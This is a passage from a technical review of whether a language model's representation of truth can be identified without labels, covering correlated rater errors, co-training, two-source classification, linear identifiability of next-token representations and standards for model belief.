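In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, independence implies that raters 1 and 2 are both wrong about 2 percent of the statements. Suppose instead that they studied the same faulty textbook, and are both wrong about 5 percent. Each is still right as often as before, but they now disagree less, and the average product of their votes rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The other two products stay the same. The formula now gives

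$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.60 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.80, \qquad c_2^2 = \frac{0.60 \times 0.24}{0.32} = 0.45,$$

which corresponds to accuracies of about 0.95 and 0.84. Neither rater has improved. The estimate for rater 3, whose errors are independent of the others', falls from 0.70 to 0.68. In a master's thesis on such models, Torrance (1994) found the same pattern, with error rates that are too low for dependent observers and too high for independent ones.

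The model also becomes overconfident about individual statements. If raters 1 and 2 vote "true" and rater 3 votes "false", the fitted model gives the statement a 98 percent chance of being true, but the correct figure is 87 percent.

Raters can make correlated errors without having learned anything from each other. Walter and Irwig note that some patients are easy to diagnose and others are borderline. Suppose three raters are always right about the easy half of the statements and right 60 percent of the time about the hard half, with independent errors in each half. Each has an accuracy of 0.80 overall. The average product of any two votes is $(1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52$, so the formula gives each rater an accuracy of 0.86.

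A fourth rater makes the independence assumption testable. If it holds, $c_1c_2 \times c_3c_4$ equals $c_1c_3 \times c_2c_4$, and both sides can be computed from the votes. With a fourth rater whose accuracy is 0.75, the shared textbook makes the left side 0.120 and the right side 0.096. Walter and Irwig warn that such tests may have little power to detect dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes.

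This check fails completely if all the raters share the same errors. Let $m$ be popular opinion about each statement, and suppose it is right 85 percent of the time. The raters know nothing beyond popular opinion, and they report it correctly with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, independently of each other. The products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the model again gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these are accuracies about popular opinion. The raters are right about the truth only 78, 71 and 64 percent of the time. More raters of the same kind would pass every test of independence and would identify popular opinion more reliably. Shared misconceptions are therefore worse than noise, because they lead the model to recover popular opinion instead of the truth. In a language model, the human-belief feature, which tracks what people would say is true, could take the place of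 $m$.

### Two views that never disagree

Two views can be enough if each determines the class without error. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, study this case with web pages. One view is the words on a page, and the other is the words in links to it. They train one classifier per view and call the pair compatible with the data if the two always agree.

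Compatible classifiers must give the same answer for any page text and link text that occur together, and so for all texts connected by a chain of such pairs. If the views are independent given the class, every page text of one class can occur with every link text of that class, so each class forms one connected group. Only four compatible pairs of classifiers then remain, which are the correct pair, its negation, and the two pairs that give every text the same answer. If the last two are excluded as collapsed solutions, the class is identified up to a label swap.

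A weak predictor can remove that last ambiguity. Blum and Mitchell prove that a weak predictor based on one view can supply noisy labels for learning a classifier on the other. Because the views are conditionally independent given the class, the predictor's mistakes depend on the other view only through its class, so they average out over many examples. If half the examples belong to each class, a predictor that is right 55 percent of the time is enough, as long as the classifiers for the other view can be learned from noisy labels. This conclusion is so strong that Blum and Mitchell take it as a reason to doubt the conditional independence assumption.

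The argument can fail if both views reveal any other property. For example, two paraphrases of a statement both show its topic, so classifiers that sort by topic are also compatible.

In their experiment, Blum and Mitchell tried to identify course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They started with 12 labeled pages and let the two classifiers label more pages for each other. The combined classifier's error fell from 11.1 to 5.0 percent, averaged over five random splits of the data. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22 percent. The method therefore worked on real pages, even though their two views were surely not quite independent. But the 12 labels had already specified which property to look for, so the result doesn't show that two views are enough to identify the right property without labels.

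### Views inside a language model

The layers of a language model are the easiest views to obtain and probably the least independent. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so much of what one layer represents carries over to the next. A second layer that only copied the first would not rule out any more candidates for the variable.

Different prompts and paraphrases look more promising, because they make the model process a statement in a new context. But the model still uses the same parameters, and the claim is still the same. Because paraphrases share a topic, a two-class model of whole activation vectors would probably fit best by dividing the statements by topic. Allowing hundreds of classes would require more views, and someone would still have to decide which classes contain the true statements.

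Reducing each view to a single vote removes most of the information about topic, but the errors can still be correlated. Some claims are hard under any prompt, which alone would make the estimated accuracies too high, as in the example with easy and hard statements. Whether a vote counts as an error also depends on whether the target is truth or the model's belief. If a model has learned a false claim and accepts it under every prompt, the votes are wrong about the world but right about what the model believes. It would be worse if every prompt led the model to give the answer people expect while its activations also encoded a different belief, because the votes would then agree but identify the wrong variable.

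Comparisons of language models suggest that different models often make the same errors. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Majority voting gives every model equal weight. Weights from a latent class model might have done better, but not on questions where the good models made the same mistake.

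*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Two models with no publicly stated relationship gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern continues, better models won't make the independence assumption more realistic. For a two-valued variable, however, two wrong answers always match, so the relevant measure is how often two views are wrong together.

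*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts, comes closer to the two-valued case. It compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation arises because events are unpredictable. For example, two forecasters who always answer "50 percent" make identical errors even if they share no misconception. The gap between models and people is harder to explain by unpredictability.

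None of these studies measured the dependence between layers or prompts of one model. Because these views share training data and parameters, their errors are likely to be at least as strongly correlated as those in the studies.

### Two sources with different rates of truth

A second population can also make up for a missing third view. Walter and Irwig describe two tests for tuberculosis given to two groups of people. If the groups have different rates of disease and each test has the same error rates in both, there are six unknowns and six free proportions, and we can estimate all the unknowns. We could replace the two groups with two collections of statements, one more reliable than the other.

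If the aim is only to rank statements from most to least likely to be true, a single activation vector per statement can replace the two tests. Let a fraction $\alpha$ of the statements from source A be true, and a fraction $\beta$ of those from source B, with $\alpha > \beta$. Assume also that true statements have the same distribution of activations in both sources, $p_1(h)$, and that false statements have the same distribution in both, $p_0(h)$. Then

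$$p_A(h) = \alpha\, p_1(h) + (1-\alpha)\, p_0(h), \qquad p_B(h) = \beta\, p_1(h) + (1-\beta)\, p_0(h).$$

A classifier that learns to tell the sources apart learns the ratio $R = p_A(h)/p_B(h)$, as in time-contrastive learning with two segments. Write $L = p_1(h)/p_0(h)$ for the ratio that we actually want, which compares how likely the activations are for a true statement and for a false one. Dividing both densities by $p_0(h)$ gives

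$$R = \frac{\alpha L + 1 - \alpha}{\beta L + 1 - \beta}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dL} = \frac{\alpha - \beta}{(\beta L + 1 - \beta)^2} > 0 .$$

So $R$ rises whenever $L$ does, and a statement that looks more typical of source A is also more likely to be true. With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, truth ratios of 9, 1 and 1/9 become source ratios of about 1.76, 1 and 0.45, which are closer together but in the same order.

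Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, give this argument for particle physics, where experimenters want to tell quark jets from gluon jets but can't label individual jets. The proof doesn't require the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, only which is larger, because swapping them reverses the order. Knowing which source is more reliable is therefore enough to determine which label is which.

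A ranking alone doesn't determine the threshold between true and false. If half of the statements to be judged are true, the right threshold is $L = 1$, where $R$ is also 1 for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For other proportions, the threshold on $R$ depends on the rates.

With known rates it is possible to measure how well a probe detects truth without a single labeled statement. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, prove that one unlabeled set does not allow this for an arbitrary classifier, whereas two sets with different rates do. With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, solving the two equations for the class distributions gives

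$$p_1 = 1.5\,p_A - 0.5\,p_B, \qquad p_0 = 2\,p_B - p_A .$$

Suppose a probe answers "true" for 74 percent of the statements from A and 42 percent of those from B. It must then answer "true" for $1.5 \times 74 - 0.5 \times 42 = 90$ percent of the true statements and $2 \times 42 - 74 = 10$ percent of the false ones. Training can minimise the error rates computed this way. The coefficients have $\alpha - \beta$ in the denominator, so the sampling noise in these estimates grows as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ approach each other.

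Lu and colleagues tested the method on images, using unlabeled sets they had mixed themselves. For handwritten digits, the error was 2.31 percent with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 4.24 percent with rates of 0.7 and 0.3. In most cases, the more distinct pair of rates gave results comparable to training with all the labels. Making the assumed rates 20 percent too high or too low changed the error on the digits by at most 0.05 percentage points. These results support the method when its assumptions hold. But Lu and colleagues drew both sets from the same labeled data, so the images within each class had the same distribution in both sets by construction.

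### Text collections as sources

Collections of text from the internet don't have this property. True statements in an encyclopedia differ from true statements on a forum in style, topic and length, and activations represent all of these. A classifier that distinguishes the two sources will use any of these differences that help.

Suppose 90 percent of the statements in source A and 30 percent of those in source B are formal, and style is otherwise unrelated to truth. A formal style then multiplies the source ratio by 3, and an informal style divides it by 7.

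| Truth ratio $L$ | Source ratio without style | Formal statement | Informal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.76 | 5.29 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.14 |
| 1/9 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.06 |

A formal statement that is probably false now ranks far above an informal one that is probably true. Truth still determines the order within each style, so a researcher who knew that style was the problem could compare only statements of the same style. But the researcher would have to do the same for every other difference between the sources, including ones nobody has noticed. Rewriting all the statements in a uniform style might remove many of these differences, though it could not change which topics each source covers.

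Misconceptions are a problem even when the two sources match in style and topic. The argument requires false statements to have the same distribution in both sources, but a careful source tends to make different mistakes from a careless one. For example, an encyclopedia may repeat a respectable but false theory that forum users mention less often. If statements of that theory make up 6 percent of the encyclopedia and 3 percent of the forum, their source ratio is 2, higher than the 1.76 of a typical true statement in the earlier example. The classifier would then rank the theory among the most certain truths. If both sources repeat a misconception equally often, its ratio is 1, so the comparison gives no reason to reject it.

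The same problem affects the questions where an unsupervised probe would be most useful. People learn that one source is more reliable than another by checking some of the sources' claims. On questions that nobody can check, the two may be equally unreliable, in which case $\alpha = \beta$ and $R$ is 1 for every statement. A researcher would have to learn the ranking from claims that people can check and hope that it carries over to the rest. Metodiev and colleagues mention a similar risk in physics, where a classifier trained on one kind of collision event may have systematic errors on another.

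## What language-model training fixes about activations

The theorems in the previous sections treat activations as data from an unknown mixing function. But a language model's activations come from training to predict the next token of a text, which restricts the form they can take. Identifiability theory can help determine which properties of the activations follow from the model's predictions alone and which could differ between two models that predict the same text equally well.

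### Next-token prediction as a contrastive task

A language model turns the text so far, called the context $x$, into a final activation vector $f(x)$. It also stores a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, and it gives each token the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}} .$$

The next-token objective has the same form as InfoNCE, with the actual next token as the positive and the rest of the vocabulary as negatives. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) places both objectives in one family, along with supervised classification. The members of this family differ mainly in the set of candidates from which the model must pick the right one.

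A language model's candidates are always the whole vocabulary, so the difference between two tokens' dot products is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, or their log odds.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

Suppose two models with activations of the same width $d$ give every token the same probability after every context. For any tokens $a$ and $b$, the log odds must then be equal:

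$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x).$$

Now choose $d$ pairs of tokens, and let the difference vectors be the columns of two square matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The $d$ equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x) = A f(x).$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every context. The final activations of the two models are therefore linear transformations of each other.

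For example, take $d = 2$ and three tokens. In the first model, the vectors for "yes" and "maybe" differ from the vector for "no" by $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In the second model, they differ by $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$. If the first model's activation is $(2,1)$, its log odds against "no" are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "maybe". The second model can match them only with the activation $(1.5, 0.5)$. In general, if the first model's activation is $(f_1, f_2)$, the second model's must be $(f_1 - f_2/2,\; f_2/2)$.

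Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible the diversity condition. It needs at least $d+1$ tokens, which is easy to meet, since even the smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. They argue that randomly initialised token vectors have essentially no chance of being exactly linearly dependent. Nearly dependent vectors could still be a problem, because inverting $L'$ would magnify any small mismatch between the two models' predictions.

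Any linear probe on one model has an equivalent on the other, because if $w \cdot f(x)$ gives some property of the text, $(A^{-\top}w)\cdot f'(x)$ gives the same number. Distances, angles and variances can differ between the two models. For example, dividing one coordinate of every activation by 100 and multiplying the same coordinate of every token vector by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged. The predictions therefore don't determine the direction along which activations vary most, which many unsupervised methods look for first.

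### Directions that predictions ignore

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirements of equal width and diversity. In its theorem, only part of an activation vector affects the predictions. This part lies in what we can call the effective subspace, roughly the directions that both the activations and the differences between token vectors use. Two models make the same predictions exactly when their effective subspaces have the same dimension and the parts of their activations and token vectors that affect the predictions are related by invertible linear maps that preserve the dot products.

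Training does not constrain the rest of the activation vector. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and all token vectors have the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of the activation then adds the same amount to every dot product and cancels out in the softmax. One model could store truth there, another the length of the text, and a third a complicated function of both, and all three could make identical predictions.

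In trained models, the components outside the effective subspace are presumably small. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often find regular patterns when they plot activations or token vectors along the directions of greatest variance. For instance, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Large components outside the effective subspace would dominate such plots and hide these patterns. The theorem doesn't explain why the components would be small. The chosen width may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture and training algorithm may favour simpler solutions.

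### Predictions that only nearly match

Real models don't make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well linear maps could align the activations of each pair. The final layers aligned much better than three earlier layers, as their theorem would suggest. In another experiment, they trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of images. The learned representations became more linearly similar with more training, more data and larger networks.

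*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* measured the mismatch between the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average error, as a share of the greatest distance between any two representations, was 21.9 percent when the coordinates could only be reordered, 15.0 percent with the best rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift, here with overall rescaling allowed), and 13.1 percent with the best linear map. The paper calls the linear alignment excellent, but the best linear map between two image autoencoders left an error of only 3.6 percent, so the linear relation seems approximate at best for Pythia.

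*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar final activations, according to the summary in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. Nielsen and colleagues also derived a different distance between distributions that does imply similar activations when it is small.

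KL divergence can be small even when two models differ greatly on rare tokens. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in a billion. This contributes only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence, but the log odds against a common token differ by about 6.9. The linear equations above use log odds without weighting them by how common the tokens are. If truth mainly affected the probabilities of rare tokens, two models could have almost the same training loss but represent truth very differently.

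### From agreement to recovery

Two language models can agree without having recovered the latent factors behind the text, just as probes can agree with each other while all measuring length. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations only to each other.

One way to close this gap is to assume that the true latent factors $z$ also determine the labels through a softmax over dot products. The derivation above then applies with $z$ in place of the second model's activations. Reizinger and colleagues prove such a result for classifiers. They assume that each class has a vector $v_c$ on a sphere and the latent vectors of its examples cluster around it with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c\cdot z}$. If all classes are equally common, the probability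 of class $c$ given $z$ is also proportional to this expression. A classifier with the lowest possible loss then recovers $z$ up to a linear map, provided there are enough classes and their vectors are spread out enough.

Their experiments on artificial data and images support this account. They also report that the labels don't need to be meaningful. Applying the theorem to text is harder. If each token is a class and the contexts before it are its examples, the contexts before "the" would all have to cluster around one point on a sphere, which seems implausible because "the" can follow almost anything.

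Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, use a model designed for text, in which the latent factors are discrete concepts such as tense, topic or sentiment. The concepts can depend on each other, but once their values are known, the context and the next token are independent. Under three conditions, the final activations satisfy

$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b,$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists $\log p(z_i = v \mid x)$ for every concept $z_i$ and every value $v$ that it can have. If truth were one of the concepts, the log probabilities of "true" and "false" would be two entries in this list.

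The first condition is diversity, and the second is that the context nearly determines every concept. This second condition is reasonable for tense or language, which a few words usually reveal, but less so for the truth of an unsettled claim, because the context and the rest of the training text may not indicate the answer.

The third condition seems the most doubtful. Any two tokens must imply almost the same distribution over concepts, and the difference must shrink toward zero as the context determines the concepts more exactly. If $H$ is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the concepts, the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1, has to be small compared with

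$$\frac{1}{\lvert \log(1-e^{-H}) \rvert},$$

which is about 0.22 for $H = 0.01$. Now suppose that statements are true in 90 percent of the cases where the next token is "true" and in 10 percent of the cases where it is "false". The distance for these two tokens is then at least 0.8. Liu and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that each token relates to only a few concepts. But one strongly related concept is enough to violate it, so the tokens that are most informative about truth are the least compatible with the theorem.

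### How many dimensions linear recovery needs

Recovery also depends on the width of the representation. Zhou and Klindt (2026) study this for classification in *Complete or Sparse*, assuming the true label probabilities are $p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$. The rank $n'$ of $W^*$ is the number of independent linear combinations of the latent factors $z$ that affect the labels. An encoder with $m$ outputs produces a representation $h(z)$, and a matrix $U$ converts it into label scores.

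If $m \ge n'$, every solution with the lowest possible loss has the form

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0 .$$

The first term, $Az$, is linear in the latent factors. The second, $\nu(z)$, lies in directions that the readout $U$ ignores, so training does not constrain it, and it need not be linear. $Az$ contains only combinations of factors that affect the labels. If truth affected no label, $Az$ would contain no trace of it, and a probe could find it only in $\nu(z)$, if at all.

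If $m < n'$, the encoder can't reproduce the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is then generically nonlinear, under some further conditions on the distribution of latent factors. They tested this with $n' = 8$ and encoders of width 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Below a width of 8, nonlinear encoders matched the label probabilities better than linear ones for all three latent distributions they tried. At widths of 8 and 10, both kinds matched them almost perfectly.

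Nobody knows $n'$ for natural text. Vocabularies are usually much larger than the width of the final layer, so the true probabilities could easily depend on more combinations of factors than the model has dimensions, in which case the guarantee of linear recovery doesn't apply. A concept might still be almost linear, especially if it strongly affects many predictions, but showing this would require separate evidence.

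### Sparsity and single concepts

Linear recovery still leaves the concepts mixed together. Zhou and Klindt describe two ways to separate them, both of which need additional assumptions.

One result applies when there are exactly as many neurons as latent factors and all factors affect the labels. The factors must be non-negative and exponentially distributed within each class, with some restrictions across classes. The neurons' outputs must also be non-negative, with fixed variance and the lowest possible average squared activity. Each neuron then represents exactly one factor. For example, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that outputs $z_1$ has an average squared activity of 2. A neuron that outputs $0.71 z_1 + 0.71 z_2$ also has a variance of about 1, but its higher mean raises its average squared activity to about 3, so minimising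 activity favours the unmixed neuron.

In simulations, encoders recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map, whether or not their outputs were non-negative. They recovered individual factors only when both the factors and the outputs were non-negative, and doing so took longer training. This result doesn't directly apply to the final activations of a typical language model, which can be negative.

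The other approach relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few factors are active at once. Suppose three concepts have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in a two-dimensional representation. The activation $(2,2)$ could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together. If at most one concept is active at a time, it must come from the third. Sparsity can therefore separate more concepts than there are dimensions. In general, if at most $k$ factors are active, separating them requires that no two different combinations of $k$ factors produce the same activation. The requirement $m \ge n'$ still holds, so the labels must depend on the factors through at most $m$ combinations.

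This result guarantees that the factors can be computed once the directions are known, but learning the directions without labels is harder. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse method that had access to the true factors during fitting recovered them almost perfectly. An unsupervised method, which also had to learn the directions, reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors when only one factor was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

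Liu and colleagues also use sparsity, because many sets of concepts could produce the same activations. They apply it to the probabilities of concepts rather than their log probabilities, because a log probability of zero means a concept is certainly present. They report that their method has advantages over sparse autoencoders on several Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, and in a downstream test with 113 datasets.

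If separate training runs recover the same concepts, easily interpretable neurons should have counterparts in other networks. Zhou and Klindt found this in all 12 comparisons of vision models, and found a weaker pattern in GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. In recordings from two macaques, the corresponding correlations were small and positive (0.158 and 0.135), and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The test used an automated interpretability score because the true latent factors are unknown. The language models were given single words, which have no truth value, so the results don't show whether models share a representation of truth.

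### Intermediate layers

Researchers usually train probes on intermediate layers, whose activations affect the predictions only through later, nonlinear layers. The linear argument doesn't apply there. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* extends identifiability to these layers with an error tolerance. Its theorem concerns two trained models with the same outputs, and it assumes that the later layers are smooth, lose no information and stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. The activations also have to fill a convex region. The intermediate activations of the two models then match up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

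$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the region the activations occupy, and $c_D$ is a constant that depends on the number of dimensions $D$. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ and the error are both zero. The paper tested this relationship with pairs of small image autoencoders, varying their activation functions to control $L$, and found that less distortion led to better agreement.

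However, the bound is too loose to be of much use for real language models. In three dimensions, $c_D$ is about 18.8. If the later layers change distances by up to 1 percent, the bound allows an error of about 2.7 times the diameter, so it guarantees nothing. To reduce the allowed error to a tenth of the diameter, the layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014 percent. $c_D$ grows with the number of dimensions, and language models have hundreds or thousands.

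The application to language models also has a gap. The theorem requires both models to have the same outputs, and the paper uses the final activations as those outputs. But equal predictions determine the final activations only up to a linear map, which can change distances by any amount. Using log probabilities as the outputs would avoid this problem, but the final readout would then also have to nearly preserve distances.

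Later layers may also discard information that an intermediate layer represents. If two statements have very different activations in a middle layer but almost the same activations later, $L$ is large and the theorem guarantees little. This could easily happen with a belief that the model doesn't express. Suppose a model represents in a middle layer that a popular claim is false, but predicts what people would say in every context. Another model could make the same predictions without representing anywhere that the claim is false, so predictions alone can't determine which of the two models we have.

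### Which direction means truth

These theorems can help justify assuming that a concept is linearly readable. If a linear probe can read truth from the part of the final activations that affects predictions, an equivalent probe exists for every other model with the same predictions. But like any linear identifiability result, the theorems don't determine which direction represents truth.

The token vectors give some directions a known meaning. The vector $g(\text{"true"}) - g(\text{"false"})$ is a linear probe for the log odds of "true" versus "false" as the next token. We can compute it without any labeled statements. Its output is the same in every model with the same predictions, but it measures only which of the two words is more likely to come next.

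Marconato and colleagues define a more flexible kind of probe by adding a question to the text. For example, we could add "Is the text written in English?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A model has their linear probing property if a linear probe on the activation before the question reproduces these probabilities for every text. They prove that, if the relevant directions lie within the effective subspaces, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

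With the question "Is this statement true?", such a probe would predict the model's answer from the statement alone. Its training labels would be the model's answers, so no person would have to know which statements are true. But this also means that if the model outputs "yes" for a popular claim that it represents as false, the correct output for the probe is "yes" too.

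## What a model's belief about truth could be

When a model's answer about a popular claim conflicts with what its middle layers represent, we have to decide which one counts as its belief. We can't use the theorems above to decide, because a variable is identifiable only if it exists and someone has specified it. "The model's belief about truth" could refer to at least five different variables, which agree on most of the simple statements researchers use to train and test probes.

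### Five candidates and four test sentences

One candidate is truth in the world, which doesn't depend on the model. Another is the model's own credence, the degree of confidence that it uses to compute its output. A model could also track consensus, what most of its training text says on a question, or the belief of whoever is speaking in the text. Predicting text requires some information about speakers' beliefs, since a flat-earther and an astronomer would finish the same sentence differently. Finally, a model computes how likely a sentence is as text, which pretraining directly rewards.

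Four sentences show where these variables differ. "Sugar makes children hyperactive" is a popular misconception, and we suppose most text on the subject repeats it. "A dragon sleeps under the mountain" comes from a novel. "Paris is not in Japan" is a negated claim. "Whales have gills" follows the false premise that whales are fish.

| | Misconception | Sentence in a novel | Negated claim | Claim after a false premise |
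|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | False | False | True | False |
| The model's credence | Unknown | Low about the world, perhaps high about the story | High | Low, unless the model accepts the premise |
| Consensus of the training text | True | False | True, though few texts state it | False |
| The speaker's belief | True | True for the narrator | No speaker given | True |
| Likelihood as text | High | High | Low | High |

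For "Paris is in France", every row would give the same answer, so a probe that classifies thousands of such sentences correctly could be tracking any of the five variables. In the notation $h = g(t, r)$, each candidate is a different choice of $t$, and $r$ includes whatever the model represents about the others.

A model may well represent several of these variables at once. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with short stories whose main character may be mistaken about something. Linear probes could accurately decode both what the character believed and what was true in the story, so finding one such variable is no evidence that it is the only one.

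### What would count as a belief

Philosophers and economists often infer what people believe from the bets they accept. This doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the winnings and may not want them. But researchers can read and edit every number inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. It sets out four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

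**Accuracy.** The decoded values should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, starting with talk about whether it is raining and leaving monetary policy for later. But a test of accuracy needs settled facts, and for those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

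**Coherence.** The values should roughly obey logic and probability theory, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". We can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, we can't count the stars in the Milky Way, but a coherent representation must give "the number is even" and "the number is odd" probabilities that add up to one. However, many other things are coherent too. The sentences that are true in some fictional world can be as consistent with each other as those that are true in ours.

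**Uniformity** requires one decoding method to work across subjects. If truth about cities lies along one direction in activation space and truth about numbers along another, a probe trained on cities can't be relied on for numbers, let alone for questions with unknown answers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is pragmatic, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that is useless to us. Linear identifiability doesn't guarantee uniformity, because it relates the activations of two models, not the directions for two subjects within one model.

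**Use.** The model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose we tell a model that it is raining and ask it whether to take an umbrella or a newspaper. If editing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

The use requirement seems the most promising way to tell a model's credence from the other candidates, but other candidates can meet it too. A model that predicts a flat-earther's next sentence also uses its representation of what the flat-earther believes, and editing that representation would also change the output. Herrmann and Levinstein require the representation to have a role appropriate to belief, but they concede that nobody understands a model's overall algorithm well enough to say in general what that role looks like. Where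 credence, consensus and the speaker's belief agree, a representation of any of them could score well on all four requirements.

Their caution comes from earlier failures. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods of measuring belief, the supervised probes of Azaria and Mitchell and the unsupervised CCS, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Supervised probes trained on sentences without negations were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences. Accuracy fell to that range even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem is more than a gap in the data. They argue that even if models have beliefs, neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough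 to single them out.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. They reject some sceptics' argument that a system trained only to predict words can't represent what is true. In their view, these sceptics confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so helps them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the view that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do. Whether any representation meets the four requirements remains an empirical question. If none does, Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it is helpful to speak of a model's beliefs.

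### Truth directions and negated statements

Much of the evidence for a linear representation of truth goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied the LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where a model might store truth, they gave it a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict. They then replaced activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including the one for the full stop, moved the verdict toward "TRUE". At the full stop, the activations for true and false statements on one topic separated clearly along the directions of greatest variance.

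These directions did not always match across topics. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in that model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as close association, could explain this. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies that Beijing is in China. Association therefore goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so a dataset of only affirmative statements can't separate the two features.

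Negation also helps separate truth from likelihood. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the largest model gave it was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For translations it was 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that works on both kinds of statement therefore can't be tracking likelihood alone. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. But because they chose statements that nobody disputes, their results leave open whether the direction represents truth or consensus.

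### How earlier sentences move a probe

A statement's position along such a direction also depends on what comes before it. Schouten and colleagues trained probes on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a premise and a hypothesis, and called each of them correct or incorrect. Some premises described a picture that the model couldn't see, and others stated school-level science. The premise effect is the change in the probe's output when the premise comes first:

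$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h),$$

where $h$ is the hypothesis and $q^+$ the affirmed premise.

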